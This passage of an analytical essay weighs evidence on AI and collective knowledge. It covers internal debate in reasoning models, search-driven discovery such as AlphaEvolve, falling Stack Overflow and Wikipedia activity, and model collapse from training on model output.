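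History is weak evidence here because people had few alternatives to cooperation, while developers can enlarge a model, train it for longer and copy it. Later tests found almost no joint problem-solving on Moltbook, which Evans and colleagues also cite as an early glimpse of the future they expect. Interaction does not guarantee variety either. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites studies in which populations of agents developed shared biases, and in which heavy communication made them settle on scientific ideas too early.

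### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues draw their other evidence from inside single models, citing *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote that paper, with a different team from the one that compared single agents with small teams.

The team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, and to related models without that training. It then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational patterns in the working: asking a question and answering it, switching to a new perspective, disagreeing with an earlier idea, and reconciling conflicting ideas.

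After an adjustment for length, the share of attempts in which R1 answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher than its counterpart's. The gap was 21 points for switching perspective and 19 points for reconciling ideas. QwQ's lead over its counterpart was larger on all three measures, and it also disagreed with itself more often.

Gemini also divided the reasoning among separate "voices". In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. To test how reliably it could do this, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This is good evidence that Gemini can separate real speakers, but its division of a model's reasoning can't be checked in the same way, because there are no real speakers to compare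 it with.

The researchers then amplified the conversational style using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active in particular contexts. One feature responded to words like "Oh!" in conversation. When the researchers strengthened it in a small model derived from R1 as the model solved number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model asked itself more questions and, on average, checked its result against the target about six more times per puzzle. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

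Conversation may not be the reason for this large improvement. People also say "Oh!" when they notice a mistake while working alone. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, gaining only about 4 points more than other random features. Weakening the "Oh!" feature lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the model's ordinary success on these puzzles seems to have depended little on it.

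A small model developed similar habits in training without being asked to. Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded it for correct puzzle answers and, to a lesser extent, for the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself. After 40 steps, a version that had first been trained on written dialogues reached 38%, while one first trained on monologues reached 28%. But the model without this earlier training eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

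The researchers decline to say whether this is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. For comparing a single AI with a network, it is better described as one process, because all the voices share the same parameters and input text, and none has information the others lack. The voices may also agree with one another too readily. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning from conversation, warns that a model's internal critic will probably be as quick to agree as an external one unless it has been trained on good examples of disputes.

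The finding supports the network less than Evans and colleagues suggest. If a single model can get some of the benefit of discussion from an internal debate, it needs a team less. They treat the internal debate as a sign that intelligence is always social. But if every reasoning model counts as a society, their prediction, like the broadest definition of the global brain, no longer rules anything out.

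### Going beyond the writers

A summary can be better than its sources even without new information. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies the players' moves in proportion finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. This is the jury theorem applied within one program, and as usual it doesn't correct mistakes that the players share.

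Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can remove that weakness when a program can check the results. In the number puzzles, an answer earned a reward if its arithmetic was correct, so the model did not need a person who could solve them. Search uses the same kind of check to choose among many attempts.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how much search can achieve. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a second program scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. DeepMind used it to look for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). The standard method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with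 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. DeepMind described this as the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years.

A summary of existing text could not have contained the new method, although the method saves only 2% and people supplied the problem, the scoring program and the earlier mathematics. The comparison with a library fits much better for subjects where no program can score the answers, such as the history of a town. There, a model can combine what people have written but cannot independently check whether they were right.

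### Fewer public questions

Models also depend on people continuing to publish. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, was an important source of training data. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the number of new questions, not counting any that the site or its users later deleted:

| Period | New questions |
| --- | --- |
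| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, just before the steepest part of the fall, but Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points out that the decline had already begun. In 2023 the site also went through a moderators' strike and changes to its policy on AI-written content, and many users had long found its moderators hostile.

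The earlier decline can explain only a small part of the later one. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 1.05 million questions in 2025, but it received roughly a tenth of that. This calculation cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of the strike or the new policies.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow to 16% below the level expected from the trend on the other forums. The estimate covers only the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when the chatbot was much weaker than later versions. It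 also assumes that nothing else changed posting on Stack Overflow relative to the other forums, which is uncertain for the Russian site because many programmers left Russia in 2022.

The mix of questions has changed too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a model to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's launch, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined most on topics with plenty of existing material, where one would expect a chatbot to do best.

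Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while more complex knowledge persists. Advanced questions do make up a larger share of questions on Stack Overflow than before, but their number has probably fallen too. The site received about 111,000 questions in an average month of 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If the shares Han and colleagues found applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,700 a month to 1,800. Losing these is probably more serious than losing basic questions, because an advanced question may have no answer anywhere else, while another basic one adds little to an archive of 24 million.

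### Fewer readers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's losses are much smaller. Pew Research Center reports that human page views fell about 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, while bots and other software viewed pages more than 88 billion times that year. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, discovered the fall only after it detected bots imitating people and corrected its figures, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. As that title suggests, some readers may have left for social media rather than chatbots.

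Google's AI Overviews, which place an AI-written answer above the search results, became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany or France that year. This difference allows a better test of whether AI answers reduce visits to websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German ones and, in a separate sample, by 4.82% relative to French ones. That amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

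The effect on searches that displayed a summary was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and most searches there showed no summary. However, the method assumes that the language editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. The German result also becomes statistically uncertain if the two editions diverged for other reasons by more than about 40% of the largest change between them before May.

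An earlier study, *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025), examined ChatGPT itself by having GPT-3.5 write articles with the same titles as popular, recently created Wikipedia pages. After ChatGPT launched, the pages that GPT-3.5 could imitate closely fell behind the others in views, because views of the others rose while theirs hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the pages it imitated badly may often have been about recent news, which could have attracted readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

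The collective depends more on people writing than on people reading. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. This is plausible because every editor starts as a reader, but nobody has yet shown it. Lyu and colleagues found about seven fewer edits a month on new pages that ChatGPT could imitate, a difference that could be due to chance. AI also does not reduce participation in every community. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

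### When models learn from models

If people publish less and more of the published text comes from software, future models will train on more text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in a 2024 Nature paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, a degradation they called "model collapse".

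When language models train on text generated by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts generated by the previous one, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of those texts mentions it, and then no later model can learn about it. Adding some of the original human texts each time can reintroduce the disease. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the models became only slightly worse.

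Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that it matters whether new data replace the old or join them. In a simple statistical model, if each generation trains only on the last one's output, the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If all the earlier data stay in the mix, including the human data, it is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times as large, however many generations follow. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Developers do keep their old data, so a sudden collapse is unlikely.

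Checking a model's answers also helps. If a model gets 30% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 79% of the accepted answers are right. With a perfect checker, all of them are right. That is why the puzzle-solving model could improve by learning from its own attempts.

None of these methods provides information about new events or products. A model that keeps every page from 2022 will not forget them, but it will not learn from them how a program released in 2026 behaves. An agent can often learn that by installing and testing the program, but it cannot discover by experiment what happened at a village meeting or how patients responded to a new drug. Someone has to record what happened, just as weather models need sensors and many AI forecasters rely on crowd estimates.

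People will still tell AI systems many such things, though less often in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that conversations with a chatbot are private. A programmer who would once have posted a bug and its solution publicly may now work it out with a chatbot, and only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from the exchange. A single AI could therefore weaken the public collective while its own supply of knowledge grew. Rival models, and people who prefer to search for themselves, would have less public material to draw on.

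Farrell and colleagues see this as an old conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it, because each side profits when the other's work is cheap. Payments or partnerships could help the websites but do not necessarily give volunteers a reason to write. OpenAI formed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content, and the number of new questions on the site fell by almost three-quarters the next year.
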